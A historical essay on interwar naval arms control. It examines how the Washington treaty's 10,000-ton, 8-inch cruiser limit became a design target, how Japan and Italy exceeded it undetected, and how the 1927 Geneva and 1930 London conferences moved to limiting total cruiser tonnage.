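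He finds the new ship no better than a 6-inch cruiser at most of a cruiser's work. It is no more effective against merchant ships, except that it can go further, and it is no better at spotting the enemy as a scout. It is worse at defending the battle line against a torpedo attack, because its guns fire more slowly. It can't run down a 33-knot light cruiser or survive contact with battleships. That leaves hunting the light cruisers that raid trade, for which fifteen or even twenty-five ships would be too few. Aircraft carriers are the only class he thinks defenceless against it, except for the Japanese *Akagi*.

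He wrote that the Navy nonetheless felt it must have these ships because they were the "most powerful ships allowed in their class" and because other navies had them. These reasons correspond to the two halves of the mechanism. The first would apply even to a navy with no rivals, so long as it could find the money. Navies would have reason to match each other without any treaty, but the treaty fixed what the others were likely to have.

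The writer expected the harm to spread to other types of warship. He argued that each type forces other navies to build one that can beat it, and that only a battlecruiser could reliably beat a treaty cruiser. The world had seven battlecruisers and, he reckoned, ten times as many treaty cruisers, a figure that must include ships that were only planned. So he expected pressure to build a new, fast 16,000-ton ship with guns of 10 inches or more. He sketched an American fleet with 15 of these, 15 small battleships in place of the existing ones, 18 treaty cruisers and 23 light cruisers. That made 71 ships, compared with the 43 then built, under construction or authorised. He also thought carriers would need 8-inch guns to defend themselves, and destroyers would grow to 1,800 tons and reach 40 knots. He concluded that the framers of the treaty apparently had no idea that by limiting certain characteristics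 they were forcing every navy to build a new type and raising costs throughout the fleet.

He did see one merit in the treaty cruiser. It used up money and tonnage that navies could otherwise have put into ships better suited to attacking trade, which made it a fairly defensive choice. He also approved of how Britain used its treaty cruisers, with six protecting trade overseas and at least two more to follow.

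The article is good evidence of what a naval officer or close observer believed, but it is less good as history. It lists Britain's County class (the *Kent*, *London* and *Norfolk* ships) among the light cruisers that navies were building before the Washington conference, when Britain designed them to the treaty's limits. This error makes it harder to date the change in cruiser design from the article than the writer supposed. His argument was also influenced by its timing. He was writing a year after the London treaty had put total limits on cruisers, so every ton the Navy put into an 8-inch ship was a ton it could not put into something else. That objection had much less force in 1924. He was confident that a 6-inch cruiser with nine to twelve guns could beat a treaty cruiser, but only, as he said himself, within the range at which 6-inch shells could penetrate.

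### Whether the United States would have built them anyway

The American case is the main difficulty for the idea that the limit worked as a target. The US Navy was sketching 8-inch cruisers of about 10,000 tons before the conference met. In March 1920 the General Board considered designs ranging from 8,250 tons with six 8-inch guns, on paper very like *York*, to 12,000 tons with eight. Opinion on the Board heavily favoured the 12,000-ton ship. The Board therefore already wanted a big cruiser before the treaty, and the treaty made the design lighter.

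The United States had a reason to build large cruisers even if no rival did. In a war with Japan its ships would have to cross the Pacific, and the treaty barred it from building new bases west of Hawaii. Its cruisers therefore needed long range, which required more fuel and a larger hull. Even the critic of 1931 accepted this. Britain had fuelling stations along the trade routes and could use cruisers of 6,500 tons, but he thought the United States needed 9,000 or more, and that ships of that size might as well carry 8-inch guns.

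Japan had its own reasons to build up to the limit. StMU Research Scholars' *More With Less* (2024), a student essay on the treaty, describes a Japanese preference for fewer but very powerful cruisers that could fight in the line of battle. That preference fits a navy that the treaty limited to three-fifths of the American tonnage in capital ships. It fits the smaller *Furutaka* and *Aoba* classes less well, and in 1924 Japan moved within a few months from those classes to the largest ship permitted.

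The objection therefore holds for the American design, but it is less convincing about the American programme. The Board had wanted large cruisers since 1920 and received none until Congress passed the act of December 1924. The Navy won the vote with comparisons to the British and Japanese fleets, which it drew up by extending the treaty's ratio and counting in treaty-sized ships. Tension with Japan also helped. The House passed the bill by 168 votes to 138 on 28 May 1924, two days after an immigration act that excluded the Japanese had badly damaged relations with Tokyo. Coolidge, who disliked competitive building and wanted a balanced budget, tried to delay the bill in December, but the Senate passed it anyway.

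American intentions also influenced the other navies. Without the treaty, a British or French planner who heard that the Americans wanted 12,000-ton cruisers could have doubted that Congress would ever pay for them. The treaty made him fairly sure that any cruisers the Americans built would be 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and the General Board could be equally sure about British and French cruisers. The limit most plausibly enlarged the cruisers of France, which in 1922 had been content with 6.1-inch guns on 7,250 tons. Even there, Grasset had been urging 10,000-ton ships, citing the Versailles limit on Germany, so the Washington treaty added a second reason and the knowledge that the other powers were working to the same figure.

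## What fitted into 10,000 tons, and who exceeded it

A cruiser's designer divided its weight among the hull, machinery, guns, armour, crew and stores. Before 1922, a navy that wanted more of one of these could build a bigger ship. The treaty capped the total at 10,000 tons, excluding fuel, so in a ship at the limit, each ton added to the engines or guns had to come off something else. This was usually the armour, because a ship can go to sea with thin armour but not with a weak hull or no engines.

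### What a knot or an inch cost

The Admiralty first wanted Britain's *Kent* class to make 33 knots. *Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions* (Sims, Bosworth and colleagues, 2005), a study by a US Navy design office, reports that the Director of Naval Construction had meant to leave out the side armour. The Admiralty settled for 31.5 knots and a belt of side armour one inch thick. The ships reached that speed on 80,000 horsepower. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so 33 knots would have taken about 92,000 horsepower, or 15 per cent more power for 5 per cent more speed.

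Armour weighs about 41 pounds per square foot for each inch of thickness. Suppose a cruiser's engines and magazines occupy 300 feet of a hull 60 feet wide. Each inch of deck armour over that space weighs about 330 tons, and each inch of a belt 12 feet deep along both sides weighs about 130 tons. Three inches on the deck and five on the sides would therefore weigh roughly 1,640 tons, about a sixth of the treaty limit.

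Each gun turret added more than its own weight to a ship, since it needed a magazine below it, armour around both and a longer hull to hold them. The Naval History and Heritage Command reproduces an American sketch from November 1923 with twelve 8-inch guns, a speed of 34 knots and no armour except light plating on the conning tower. The Navy found even this design too heavy and too costly.

Some designers made the armour part of the hull's structure. Builders normally bolted armour on to a finished hull over a wooden backing, so it added weight but little strength. The British cruiser *Arethusa*, completed in 1914, had a belt of tough steel riveted into the hull, which stiffened the ship and saved the weight of the backing and bolts. Japan used the same method in *Yubari* and the *Furutaka* class.

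American designers tried a different way to save weight. Sims and colleagues describe designs that carried drinking water in the overhanging backs of the turrets, where it would balance the guns and might not count towards the limit. Drinking water did count, so this should have saved nothing.

### *Pensacola* and *Kent*

*Pensacola*, the first American cruiser designed to the treaty, and the British *Kent* show two ways to spend the allowance.

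| | *Pensacola* | *Kent* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement as built | 9,100 tons | about 9,800 tons |
| 8-inch guns | 10, in four turrets | 8, in four turrets |
| Horsepower | 107,000 | 80,000 |
| Speed | 32.5 knots | 31.5 knots |
| Length overall | 585 feet | 630 feet |
| Side armour | 2.5 to 4 inches | 1 inch |
| Main deck armour | 1 to 1.75 inches | about 1.25 inches |

The American ship had more guns, more power and thicker side armour on 700 fewer tons. Most of the difference must lie in the hull. *Kent* was 45 feet longer and 3 feet wider, and stood high out of the water, which made it a good ship for long patrols on distant stations. It also needed a larger hull to carry its oil, which could exceed 3,200 tons. Its turrets were complicated too, because the Admiralty wanted guns that could also fire at aircraft, though they proved too slow for this.

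*Pensacola*'s designers fitted ten guns by accepting a low hull, which made the ship less seaworthy. The next American class, *Northampton*, carried one gun fewer to correct this. Its nine guns fitted into three triple turrets, which saved a turret and the armour and hull length that went with it.

Neither ship was protected against 8-inch guns like its own. *Pensacola*'s armour protected the engines and magazines against destroyers' 5.1-inch shells at medium range, according to the reference site Navypedia, but 8-inch shells could get through at any distance. The ship was supposed to fight light cruisers from far enough away that their 6-inch shells would do little harm. That plan failed against another treaty cruiser, and *Treaty Cruisers* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1931) concluded that such ships could not survive each other's fire for long.

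British critics agreed with him. In March 1931 a United Press Association cable, *Royal Navy Cruisers*, relayed a *Daily Telegraph* report that the Royal Navy would build no more ships of the Washington type, whatever the treaties allowed. The newspaper compared these cruisers to the early British battlecruisers, three of which blew up at Jutland. But the battlecruisers had faced much larger guns than the treaties allowed on any cruiser. Protection also depended on more than the thickness of the armour. In 1939 a contributor to the U.S. Naval Institute's journal suggested that better theories of protection might have made the new cruisers much less vulnerable than older ones with similar armour.

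### American ships that came out too light

*Pensacola*'s thin armour was partly the result of a mistake. Its sister ship *Salt Lake City* was meant to weigh 11,568 tons with a full load, including fuel, but weighed 10,666 when the builders delivered it, about 900 tons less. Its standard displacement was also about 900 tons below the limit. *Northampton* came out about 600 tons light at full load. At the rates above, 900 tons would have allowed two more inches of armour on the deck and nearly two more on the sides.

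Sims and colleagues attribute the ships' low weight to cautious estimates. The Navy's designers had little experience of controlling weight and had to predict a ship's displacement years before anyone could measure it, and their predictions were too high. By the time they understood how light *Salt Lake City* would be, the *Northampton* class was already under construction, so the Navy could make some last-minute changes but could not redesign the ships.

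The error made the ships worse at sea. With so little weight high up, they were too stable and snapped back upright after each wave instead of rolling slowly. Early in 1931, *Salt Lake City* rolled so violently on the way to Guantánamo that its topmast broke, and with it the long-range radio. Builders had also made the structure too light. The sterns shook at high speed, firing all three guns of a turret together damaged the hull, and *Time* magazine reported defects in the heavy sternposts of five of the new ships.

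The Navy had meant these eight ships to use the whole allowance, so they belong with the ships designed up to the limit. Their true weights put them outside a 5 per cent band around the limit and make them look like moderate designs.

### Better armour within the same limit

Later ships had better protection, because designers learned where earlier ships had wasted weight and because several navies gave up speed. France's *Duquesne* had 120,000 horsepower, made more than 33 knots, and had no armour except boxes of plate just over an inch thick around the magazines. For the *Suffren* class, French designers kept the same hull dimensions and reduced the engine power to free weight for more protection. *Algérie*, completed in 1934, had still more protection and an improved gun.

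The American change came partway through an order for five *Portland*-class ships. The designs for the next class were so much better that the Navy tried to switch all five. Private yards already held contracts for *Portland* and *Indianapolis*, and changing these would have cost too much. The other three were at Navy yards, which built them as part of the *New Orleans* class. The designers now had more accurate estimates, so they could use the tonnage left unused in *Pensacola*. They also omitted torpedo tubes, after war games suggested that cruisers would rarely fire them. According to the reference article *New Orleans class cruiser*, the hull was also shorter and carried less fuel.

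A newspaper report from the time, *Show New Cruisers Well Protected*, described the armoured decks of the last American treaty cruisers as the strongest yet put into a ship of the type, able to stop an 8-inch shell over part of its range. Some officers wanted still more armour on the final ships, even if it made them slower, but the Navy's high command apparently preferred to keep the speed.

Italy's *Zara* class carried eight 8-inch guns, like the French cruisers, but had much better protection. Its engines produced 95,000 horsepower, a fifth less than *Duquesne*'s, which accounts for some of the improvement. But *Zara*'s sister *Fiume* weighed 11,680 tons, according to Sims and colleagues. The extra 1,680 tons is slightly more than the weight of all the deck and side armour in the example above. *Zara* is therefore weak evidence of what a good designer could fit into 10,000 tons, and *New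 Orleans* is a fairer test.

### Japan's *Myoko* and *Takao* classes

The Japanese case is the best documented, and it involved both error and deceit. The *Myoko* class was originally required to have eight guns, eight torpedo tubes and a speed of 35.5 knots. The designer, Hiraga Yuzuru, persuaded the naval staff to take ten guns, accept a shorter range and leave out the torpedoes, which he thought were as dangerous to the ship as to the enemy. According to Weapons and Warfare, the staff approved this design in August 1923 at exactly 10,000 tons, or 11,850 metric tons in trial condition, with two-thirds of the fuel and other supplies aboard.

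After another designer succeeded Hiraga, the navy's torpedo branch won back the tubes he had taken out, first eight and later twelve. The staff also added two smaller guns and, in 1928, more crew accommodation. It calculated that these changes would add 500 metric tons. Since the approved design had no margin, the staff knew that the ships would break the limit.

*Nachi*, the first to be completed, weighed 13,338 metric tons in the trial condition, almost 1,490 more than the approved design and almost 990 more than the revised estimate. By this account, Japan chose about a third of the excess and did not foresee the rest. The earlier *Kako*, of the *Furutaka* class, supports the idea that Japanese designers simply underestimated weight. It also came out far heavier than planned, but its 7,100-ton design was well below the limit, so its designers had no reason to evade the treaty.

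The published figures for *Myoko*'s standard displacement differ, mostly because of the conversion from trial weight. Sims and colleagues give 10,940 tons. Weapons and Warfare raises 10,000 tons by the same percentage as the trial weight and gets about 11,250, but this treats fuel and water as if they grew heavier with the hull. Subtracting the planned allowance for them from *Nachi*'s trial weight leaves about 11,450 tons. The reference article *Myōkō-class cruiser* gives 11,633, which is also about 11,450 if the figure is in metric tons. On that reading, all these figures are between 9 and 15 per cent over the limit.

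The extra weight made the ships float deeper than their designers had intended, leaving only six feet of the armour belt above the water amidships and about a foot at the ends. *Nachi* exceeded 35.5 knots in its speed trials, but the navy ran them at the ship's predicted weight, about 1,000 tons below its actual weight.

Whatever the causes of the excess, the declaration was false. Japan reported the *Myoko* class as complying with the treaty after its own trials had shown otherwise. It then declared the *Takao* class at 9,850 tons, less than *Myoko*, when the ships weighed about 11,350. Sims and colleagues explain that the Japanese were so pleased with *Myoko* that they refused to give up any of its capabilities in the next class. Japan had laid down the *Takao*s in 1927 and 1928, before *Nachi*'s trials, so the designers may have begun with the same mistaken estimates. They could no longer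 have believed them by 1932, when the ships entered service. (The same study puts Japan's worst excess at 30 per cent, which probably refers to *Mogami*, a later light cruiser declared at 8,500 tons.)

American sailors in the Second World War used recognition sheets that still repeated the false figures. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Nachi Class* gives 10,000 tons, and its *Atago Class* (1942), issued that October for the *Takao* type, gives 9,850. Both sheets also list 21-inch torpedo tubes, although *Myoko* had been designed for 24-inch ones. The sheets may have left out some of what naval intelligence knew, but the compilers apparently had no better weight that they were willing to print.

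### Italy's *Zara* class

There is less evidence about Italian intentions, because there is no similar record of one addition after another. Sims and colleagues say only that the Italian government did not admit to exceeding the limit, and that these were probably the first cruisers to cheat outright. They can hardly mean the first overweight cruisers, since *Myoko* entered service earlier. An excess of 17 per cent is hard to attribute to bad luck in a class whose main advantage was its armour, though some of it could have been unplanned.

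Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia* lists *Gorizia*, another ship of the class, at a standard displacement of 11,870 metric tons. That is 11,683 treaty tons, which agrees with the figure for *Fiume*.

In August 1936, during the Spanish Civil War, an explosion of aviation fuel blew out part of the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*'s bow, and the ship put into Gibraltar for repairs. According to Last Stand on Zombie Island, a military history blog, the British dockyard found the ship grossly overweight and reported this to London, but Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, never raised it with Rome. The blog cites no document for this.

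### Why the County class has so many weights

Reference works give Britain's *Kent*-class ships, the first of the Counties, standard displacements from 9,750 to 10,900 tons. The figures mostly describe the same ships at different dates, so the higher ones don't necessarily mean that Britain cheated too.

Navypedia gives 9,750 to 9,870 tons for the ships as built, and about 10,900 at the end of their careers. The British ships of the class received new side armour and anti-aircraft guns between 1935 and 1938. *Allied Warships*, a reference list, gives 10,300 tons after those changes and 10,900 after wartime additions. Tables that give an average of 10,400 tons therefore use figures for the rebuilt ships.

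Historians still disagree about the ships' standard displacement after the refits. H. Trevor Lenton estimated about 10,600 tons, starting from *Kent*'s full load of 14,197. His method is reasonable, since the ships as built carried about 3,660 tons of fuel and reserve water that standard displacement excludes, and subtracting that leaves a little over 10,500. Leo Marriott gives 10,300, and says the five powers had unofficially accepted that refits could take a ship 300 tons over the limit. *Kent* just met that tolerance by Marriott's figure but exceeded it by Lenton's.

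The Admiralty tried to stay within the limit by removing a deck from the after part of two ships and stripping down a new anti-aircraft mounting, an exercise that one historian called "ridiculous punctiliousness". The ships still went over, and Lenton doubts that the Admiralty ever told the government, with war approaching and more urgent matters to deal with. The 1922 treaty also expired at the end of 1936, partway through the refits. Britain seems to have built its ships within the limit and later let them grow past it.

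The table compares each class as its navy declared it with what later sources give for the ships as built.

| Class | Declared tons | Later figures, as built | Compared with 10,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pensacola* | 9,100 | 9,100 | 9 per cent under |
| *Kent* | 9,800 | 9,750–9,870 | 1 to 3 per cent under |
| *Myoko* | 10,000 | 10,940–11,450 | 9 to 15 per cent over |
| *Takao* | 9,850 | 11,350 | 14 per cent over |
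| *Zara* | 10,000 | 11,680 | 17 per cent over |

### No right to inspect

Each navy weighed its own cruisers, and the 1922 treaty gave no other power the right to board, measure or dock them. A false tonnage could therefore go uncorrected until a rival discovered it by other means.

Foreign observers could learn a good deal about a cruiser's weight without inspecting it, by seeing how deep it sat in the water, but they couldn't tell how much of that weight was fuel. A cruiser 600 feet long and 65 wide sits about a foot deeper for every 780 tons added, so *Zara*'s excess would have put it a little over two feet deeper. A full load of oil could lower a cruiser by three or four feet. To separate the ship's weight from its fuel, an attaché reading the draught marks from a quay also needed the tank readings and the shape of the hull below water, which a dockyard could get more easily.

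Engineers also could not prove a breach from a ship's published guns and speed. Ten guns, a 4-inch belt and 35 knots were a lot to fit into 10,000 tons. But American designers had just built a ten-gun cruiser that came out 900 tons under the limit, so they had little basis for saying that a rival could not have done better.

The treaty also contained no penalty for an overweight cruiser. Sims and colleagues remark that nobody seems to have considered what would happen if a finished ship exceeded the limit, and that "the answer, it soon developed, was nothing". So an honest navy that overestimated a new ship's weight lost armour, as the United States did, while a navy that underestimated it and kept quiet got a more powerful ship.

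The Washington treaty classed any cruiser over 10,000 tons as a capital ship, so the eight ships of the *Myoko* and *Takao* classes should have counted against Japan's battle fleet. Even at the lowest estimates they came to about 89,000 tons, more than a quarter of the 315,000 that Japan was allowed. The three *Zara*s that Italy laid down before the London treaty came to 35,000 tons, a fifth of its allowance. Another government could have applied the rule only if it knew the true weights and was willing to make the accusation. In 1936 Britain apparently knew that *Gorizia* was overweight, but the treaty had only four months left to run.

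## From limiting each ship to limiting totals: Geneva 1927 and London 1930

The number of cruisers, not their excess weight, brought the naval powers back to negotiations. In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the Washington signatories to Geneva to set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy declined. The United States, the British Empire and Japan met from 20 June to 4 August but could not agree on cruisers. In London in 1930, the same three agreed to the first caps on each power's total cruiser tonnage.

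### What each navy wanted

Hugh Gibson, who led the American delegation, opened by proposing low totals of 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for the United States and the British Empire, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. Papers Past's *Three Proposals* reported these figures the next day. According to Braisted, the US Navy's General Board wanted all cruisers in a single category because it feared that any subdivision would force the United States to build small ships with too little range. The Board regarded a total above 400,000 tons as practically no limit.

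William Bridgeman, the First Lord of the Admiralty, proposed almost the reverse. He wanted the powers to apply the 5:5:3 ratio to 8-inch cruisers, fix their number, and then limit every later cruiser to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. The historian Richard Fanning notes in *Peace and Disarmament* (1994) that Bridgeman's opening speech avoided total tonnage. Within days it emerged that Britain wanted 607,950 tons, for 15 heavy and 55 light cruisers, twice the most that Gibson had offered.

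Admiral Jellicoe defended the total of 70 cruisers at a public session on 14 July. He said a fleet needed five cruisers for every three capital ships, so a fleet of 15 capital ships needed 25. That left 45 to protect trade. Twelve of those would be refitting or refuelling at any moment, leaving 33 to watch 80,000 miles of sea routes, about one ship for every 2,500 miles.

Jellicoe also admitted that the navy could not keep raiders off the routes altogether. Fanning concludes that Jellicoe had shown 70 cruisers, or any other number, to be inadequate. That is a little harsh, since a shorter gap between patrols helps even if raiders can still get through. But the calculation gives no reason to stop at 70. The British also claimed to need 70 cruisers whatever other navies built, yet Austen Chamberlain, the Foreign Secretary, told the American ambassador that if the United States built up to the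 British level, Japan would build more and Britain would have to follow.

The American reasons were mostly geographical. The United States had few bases abroad, so it wanted ships with long range. It also feared British merchant ships. *Time*'s *Cruiser Crux* reported the delegation's view that a 7,500-ton limit would turn more than 40 fast British steamers into potential cruisers. An armed liner would be a much closer match for a small cruiser with 6-inch guns than for a 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns. The General Board estimated that Britain had five times as many large ships suitable for conversion as the United States.

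Japan cared more about its ratio than about the type of ship. Its naval planners had calculated that they needed 70 per cent of an enemy's strength to win in home waters, according to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), and the Washington ratio gave them only 60 per cent in capital ships.

Britain was in effect asking the others to lower the per-ship limit that it had accepted five years earlier. Bridgeman, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, explained why in a speech a week after the talks ended. He said the 10,000-ton, 8-inch maximum had been a mistake because the figures "tended at once to become standard", according to Papers Past's *Much Useful Work*. This is direct testimony that the limit had become a target, but Bridgeman had a failed conference to explain and a smaller cruiser to promote, and his own navy had laid down more treaty cruisers than any other.

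### Why the Geneva talks failed

On 5 July the Americans announced that they would consider no total above 400,000 tons, and the British took this as an ultimatum. Japan then suggested 450,000 tons for each of the larger navies and 300,000 for itself.

In the middle of the month the British and Japanese delegates worked out a compromise. Britain and the United States would each have up to 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined, and Japan 325,000. The two larger navies would have twelve heavy cruisers each and Japan eight, and all later light cruisers would carry 6-inch guns. Gibson's naval advisers persuaded him to recommend against the compromise. They had earlier talked him out of asking Washington to accept fifteen heavy cruisers instead of twenty-five.

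The British Cabinet was no more enthusiastic. It recalled Bridgeman and his fellow delegate, Lord Robert Cecil, for consultations, and on 19 July Gibson reported that Bridgeman had said they would be away for about a week (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Gibson) to the Secretary of State*). Admiral Beatty, the professional head of the navy, was ready to consider 8-inch guns on smaller cruisers if the other powers refused the 6-inch gun, but the Cabinet decided to hold out for the 6-inch gun.

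According to Time, the British and Americans agreed on 450,000 tons of cruisers as a basis for discussion, but they still disagreed about guns. Britain's last proposal again barred 8-inch guns from light cruisers, while the Americans wanted to put them on whatever cruisers they built. It was probably easier for the two governments to compromise between 300,000 and 600,000 tons than to agree on what a cruiser was for.

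Governments concluded that naval specialists could not reach an agreement and should only advise, according to *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*, a chapter on the diplomacy between the conferences. Fanning also blames the political leaders. Coolidge wanted a treaty only if it required no concessions, and Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, took little interest. American shipbuilders had also sent a paid lobbyist, William Shearer, who fed journalists anti-British material, though Fanning thinks he made little difference.

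### The building that followed

The conference's failure helped the US Navy get new ships from Congress. The General Board drew up a programme of 71 ships, including 25 heavy cruisers, at a cost of $725 million. Churches and peace societies flooded Congress with letters, and the chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee withdrew the bill. Its replacement, for fifteen heavy cruisers and an aircraft carrier, passed the House in 1928 and the Senate in February 1929. Charles Abernathy, a congressman from North Carolina, said he would have voted against new ships before the conference failed.

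By then the United States had 33 cruisers built, building or authorised. Of these, 23 were heavy cruisers and the other ten were *Omaha*s of about 7,000 tons each. Together they would come to just over 300,000 tons, the total Gibson had offered at Geneva. The conference's failure helped persuade Congress to pay for a fleet of that size, but it did not lead the Americans to plan a larger one.

In the autumn after the conference, Britain announced that it would build only one of the three cruisers planned for the next year, Time reported, and in January 1928 Bridgeman cancelled the heavy cruiser in the 1928 programme. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, had argued during the talks that if Britain built slowly, the Americans would probably do the same. They did not, although the British cuts may have helped opponents of the original 71-ship American programme.

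### The Anglo-French proposal of 1928

Britain next sought an agreement with France. At the League of Nations, where a Preparatory Commission was trying to draft a general disarmament treaty, Britain had wanted a separate limit for each class of ship, while France wanted one total that each navy could divide as it liked. Early in 1928 the French navy suggested restricting only heavy cruisers and leaving those with 6-inch guns unlimited. Britain accepted that summer. Under the agreement, every great power would have the same allowance of heavy cruisers, and of submarines above 600 tons.

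The plan would have given Britain everything it had failed to win at Geneva, leaving its small cruisers unlimited while tightly limiting the type the Americans preferred. Lord Cushenden, the British delegate at the Commission, warned his colleagues that Washington would never accept it, and the United States rejected it in September 1928.

Admiral Hilary Jones, who had been a delegate at Geneva, objected to the plan because limiting only the few classes that suited one country would increase competition in the others. He wrote that "we must not close the spigot and leave the bunghole open". This is diversion, the movement of competition from what a rule limits to what it leaves free. His objection applied equally to the 1922 treaty, which had limited the total tonnage of battleships but not of cruisers.

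The episode helped American shipbuilding more than it helped arms control. A few days after seeing the terms, Secretary of State Frank Kellogg concluded that the best answer was to pass the naval bill as soon as possible.

### The yardstick

Jones also helped to find a way out. In February 1929 he suggested to the State Department a formula for valuing 6-inch cruisers in terms of the 10,000-ton, 8-inch ship. Gibson offered the idea to the Preparatory Commission in April, and it became known as the yardstick. It would rate cruisers by displacement, age and guns together, so two fleets of different ships could count as equal without having the same tonnage.

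The Americans did not tell the British what values they used, and the two governments never agreed on a formula. The simplest version that fits Braisted's description multiplies a ship's displacement by a value for its guns and a value for its age. Jones set the gun value at 0.96 for 6-inch guns and 1.00 for 8-inch guns. He thought a cruiser at the end of its twenty-year life was worth 60 per cent of a new one, while the General Board put it at 50 per cent.

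| Ship | Displacement | Gun value | Age value | Equivalent tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 8-inch cruiser | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| New 6-inch cruiser | 7,500 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 7,200 |
| The same 6-inch cruiser at twenty years, by Jones's age value | 7,500 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 4,320 |
| The same ship, by the General Board's age value | 7,500 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 3,600 |

To match 10,000 tons of new 8-inch cruisers, a navy would need about 10,400 tons of new 6-inch ones (10,000 ÷ 0.96). The gun value therefore reduces a ship's counted tonnage very little, while the age value reduces it a great deal. The yardstick could help reconcile the two fleets mainly because many British cruisers were old. It would have been less useful for deciding how many new heavy cruisers the Americans could build.

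Ramsay MacDonald, who became prime minister in 1929, used different values. He thought one large cruiser was equal to between two and a half and four and a half small ones. If the small ones were of 5,000 tons, a ton of light cruiser was worth between 0.44 and 0.80 of a ton of heavy cruiser, and less if they were bigger. Each side gave a high value to the ships the other wanted to keep, so that those ships would use up more of the other's allowance. Jones's figure, for example, counted Britain's small cruisers at almost their full tonnage.

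The General Board distrusted the method. It argued that the results were subjective, because they depended on the values chosen for guns and age, while tonnage was an objective measure. The Board did not yet know that some navies' declared tonnages were unreliable. On 11 September 1929 President Herbert Hoover called its members to the White House and asked them for figures that would represent parity under the yardstick. Henry Stimson, his Secretary of State, later recalled that Jones had dismissed the yardstick as camouflage.

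By then ordinary bargaining had closed most of the gap between Britain and the United States. Britain had come down from 70 cruisers to 50, with a total of 339,000 tons. It would accept 18 American heavy cruisers, but the Board insisted on 21. MacDonald argued that if the Americans had more than 18, the Japanese would ask for more too, and Australia and New Zealand would not feel safe. In February 1930, soon after the London conference opened, American and British delegates agreed that a yardstick was impossible.

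### The American argument over the 8-inch gun

Politicians led Hoover's delegation in London, and Admiral William Pratt, who went with them, disagreed with the General Board. Most of Pratt's technical staff agreed with him. Captain A. H. Van Keuren, the navy's chief of design, told the delegates that the treaty cruiser was "an artificial type", whose designers had sacrificed protection for speed and heavy guns. Captain Harry Yarnell, the chief engineer, wanted a 10,000-ton ship with twelve 6-inch guns instead.

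The Board's answer had not changed. One of its members, Rear Admiral Andrew Long, had told Congress in 1928 that a 10,000-ton ship with 6-inch guns would have no chance against one with 8-inch guns. The two groups were partly talking about different weapons. The Board was thinking of the old 6-inch gun of the *Omaha* class, which crews loaded with bags of powder, and Pratt of a new model that fired faster.

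The delegation's draft plan gave up three of the 21 heavy cruisers and raised the allowance of new 6-inch ships from 35,000 tons to 70,000. By Jones's gun value this was a good trade, since the extra 35,000 tons were worth 33,600 and the three heavy cruisers 30,000. He still opposed it because he wanted the range and survivability of the larger ship, which the gun value could not measure. The delegates voted for 18 heavy cruisers on 4 February, and Hoover cabled his approval the next day.

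MacDonald then tried to bring back the smaller cruiser. On 11 February the British proposed a limit of 6,000 to 7,000 tons for each light cruiser. Stimson refused any limit below 10,000 tons, so the new category kept the old one.

### What the London treaty fixed

The five powers signed the treaty on 22 April 1930. Its text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, defines a cruiser as any surface warship, other than a capital ship or carrier, that displaces more than 1,850 tons or has a gun above 5.1 inches. Article 15 divides cruisers by their guns alone. Heavy cruisers, which the treaty calls sub-category (a), have guns above 6.1 inches. Light cruisers, which it calls sub-category (b), have guns of 6.1 inches or less.

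Article 16 sets the tonnage each navy could have in service on 31 December 1936. The totals and percentages in this table are calculated from its figures.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers, number | 18 | 15 | 12 | 67% |
| Heavy cruisers, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers, tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
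| All cruisers, tons | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 | 65% |
| Destroyers, tons | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines, tons | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All of these, tons | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

The heavy-cruiser limit froze Britain and Japan at the number of 8-inch cruisers they had laid down between the two treaties, which was fifteen for the British Empire and twelve for Japan. Japan's tonnage limit also matches its ships, four of 7,100 tons and eight of 10,000, which total 108,400 tons. The United States had begun ten when it signed and could build eight more, but it gave up the other five of the 23 that Congress had authorised.

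Britain's old *Hawkins*-class cruisers now counted as heavy cruisers because of their 7.5-inch guns. The treaty let Britain dispose of two of them early, in 1936, and replace them with 6-inch cruisers.

Article 18 allowed the United States to build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy cruisers. At that rate a ton of light cruiser was worth 0.66 of a ton of heavy, far below Jones's 0.96. The figure follows from the gap between the British and American cruiser totals rather than from a technical comparison of the ships. The American total was 15,500 tons smaller. Divided among three ships, that is 5,166 tons each, which added to the 10,000 tons given up makes 15,166. If the Americans made all three exchanges, their cruiser tonnage would equal Britain's, but they would have three fewer 8-inch ships.

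Several other rules made the totals harder to evade. A navy could replace a worn-out heavy cruiser only with another heavy cruiser, and a light cruiser only with another light one. It could transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the total for the category receiving it. Within a month of laying down or completing a cruiser, each government had to tell the others the ship's standard displacement, dimensions, draught and largest gun. Governments had not previously had to report this for their own cruisers, and they still had no right to inspect each other's.

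Every large cruiser now used up tonnage that could have gone into smaller ones. But the treaty also capped the number of heavy cruisers, which favored larger ships. The United States was allowed 18 heavy cruisers totaling 180,000 tons, so it had no reason to make any of them smaller than 10,000 tons.

### Why France and Italy stayed out

France and Italy signed the treaty, but Part III, which set the cruiser, destroyer and submarine totals, bound only the United States, the British Empire and Japan. France and Italy could not agree on a ratio between their own fleets. Italy demanded parity. France replied that it had coasts and colonies well beyond the Mediterranean, and it did not want to concede equality to an increasingly militant neighbour. Dino Grandi, the Italian foreign minister, claimed he would be shot at the first station across the border if he went home having accepted the French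 terms.

France might have solved the problem by taking a total large enough to leave Italy behind even at parity with its actual needs. But that would have improved France's ratio to Britain, and Britain would then have wanted more than its agreement with the Americans allowed. By 12 February the French were asking for ten heavy cruisers. They also wanted a promise of military support before they limited anything, but did not get one. Their government fell on 18 February, during the talks.

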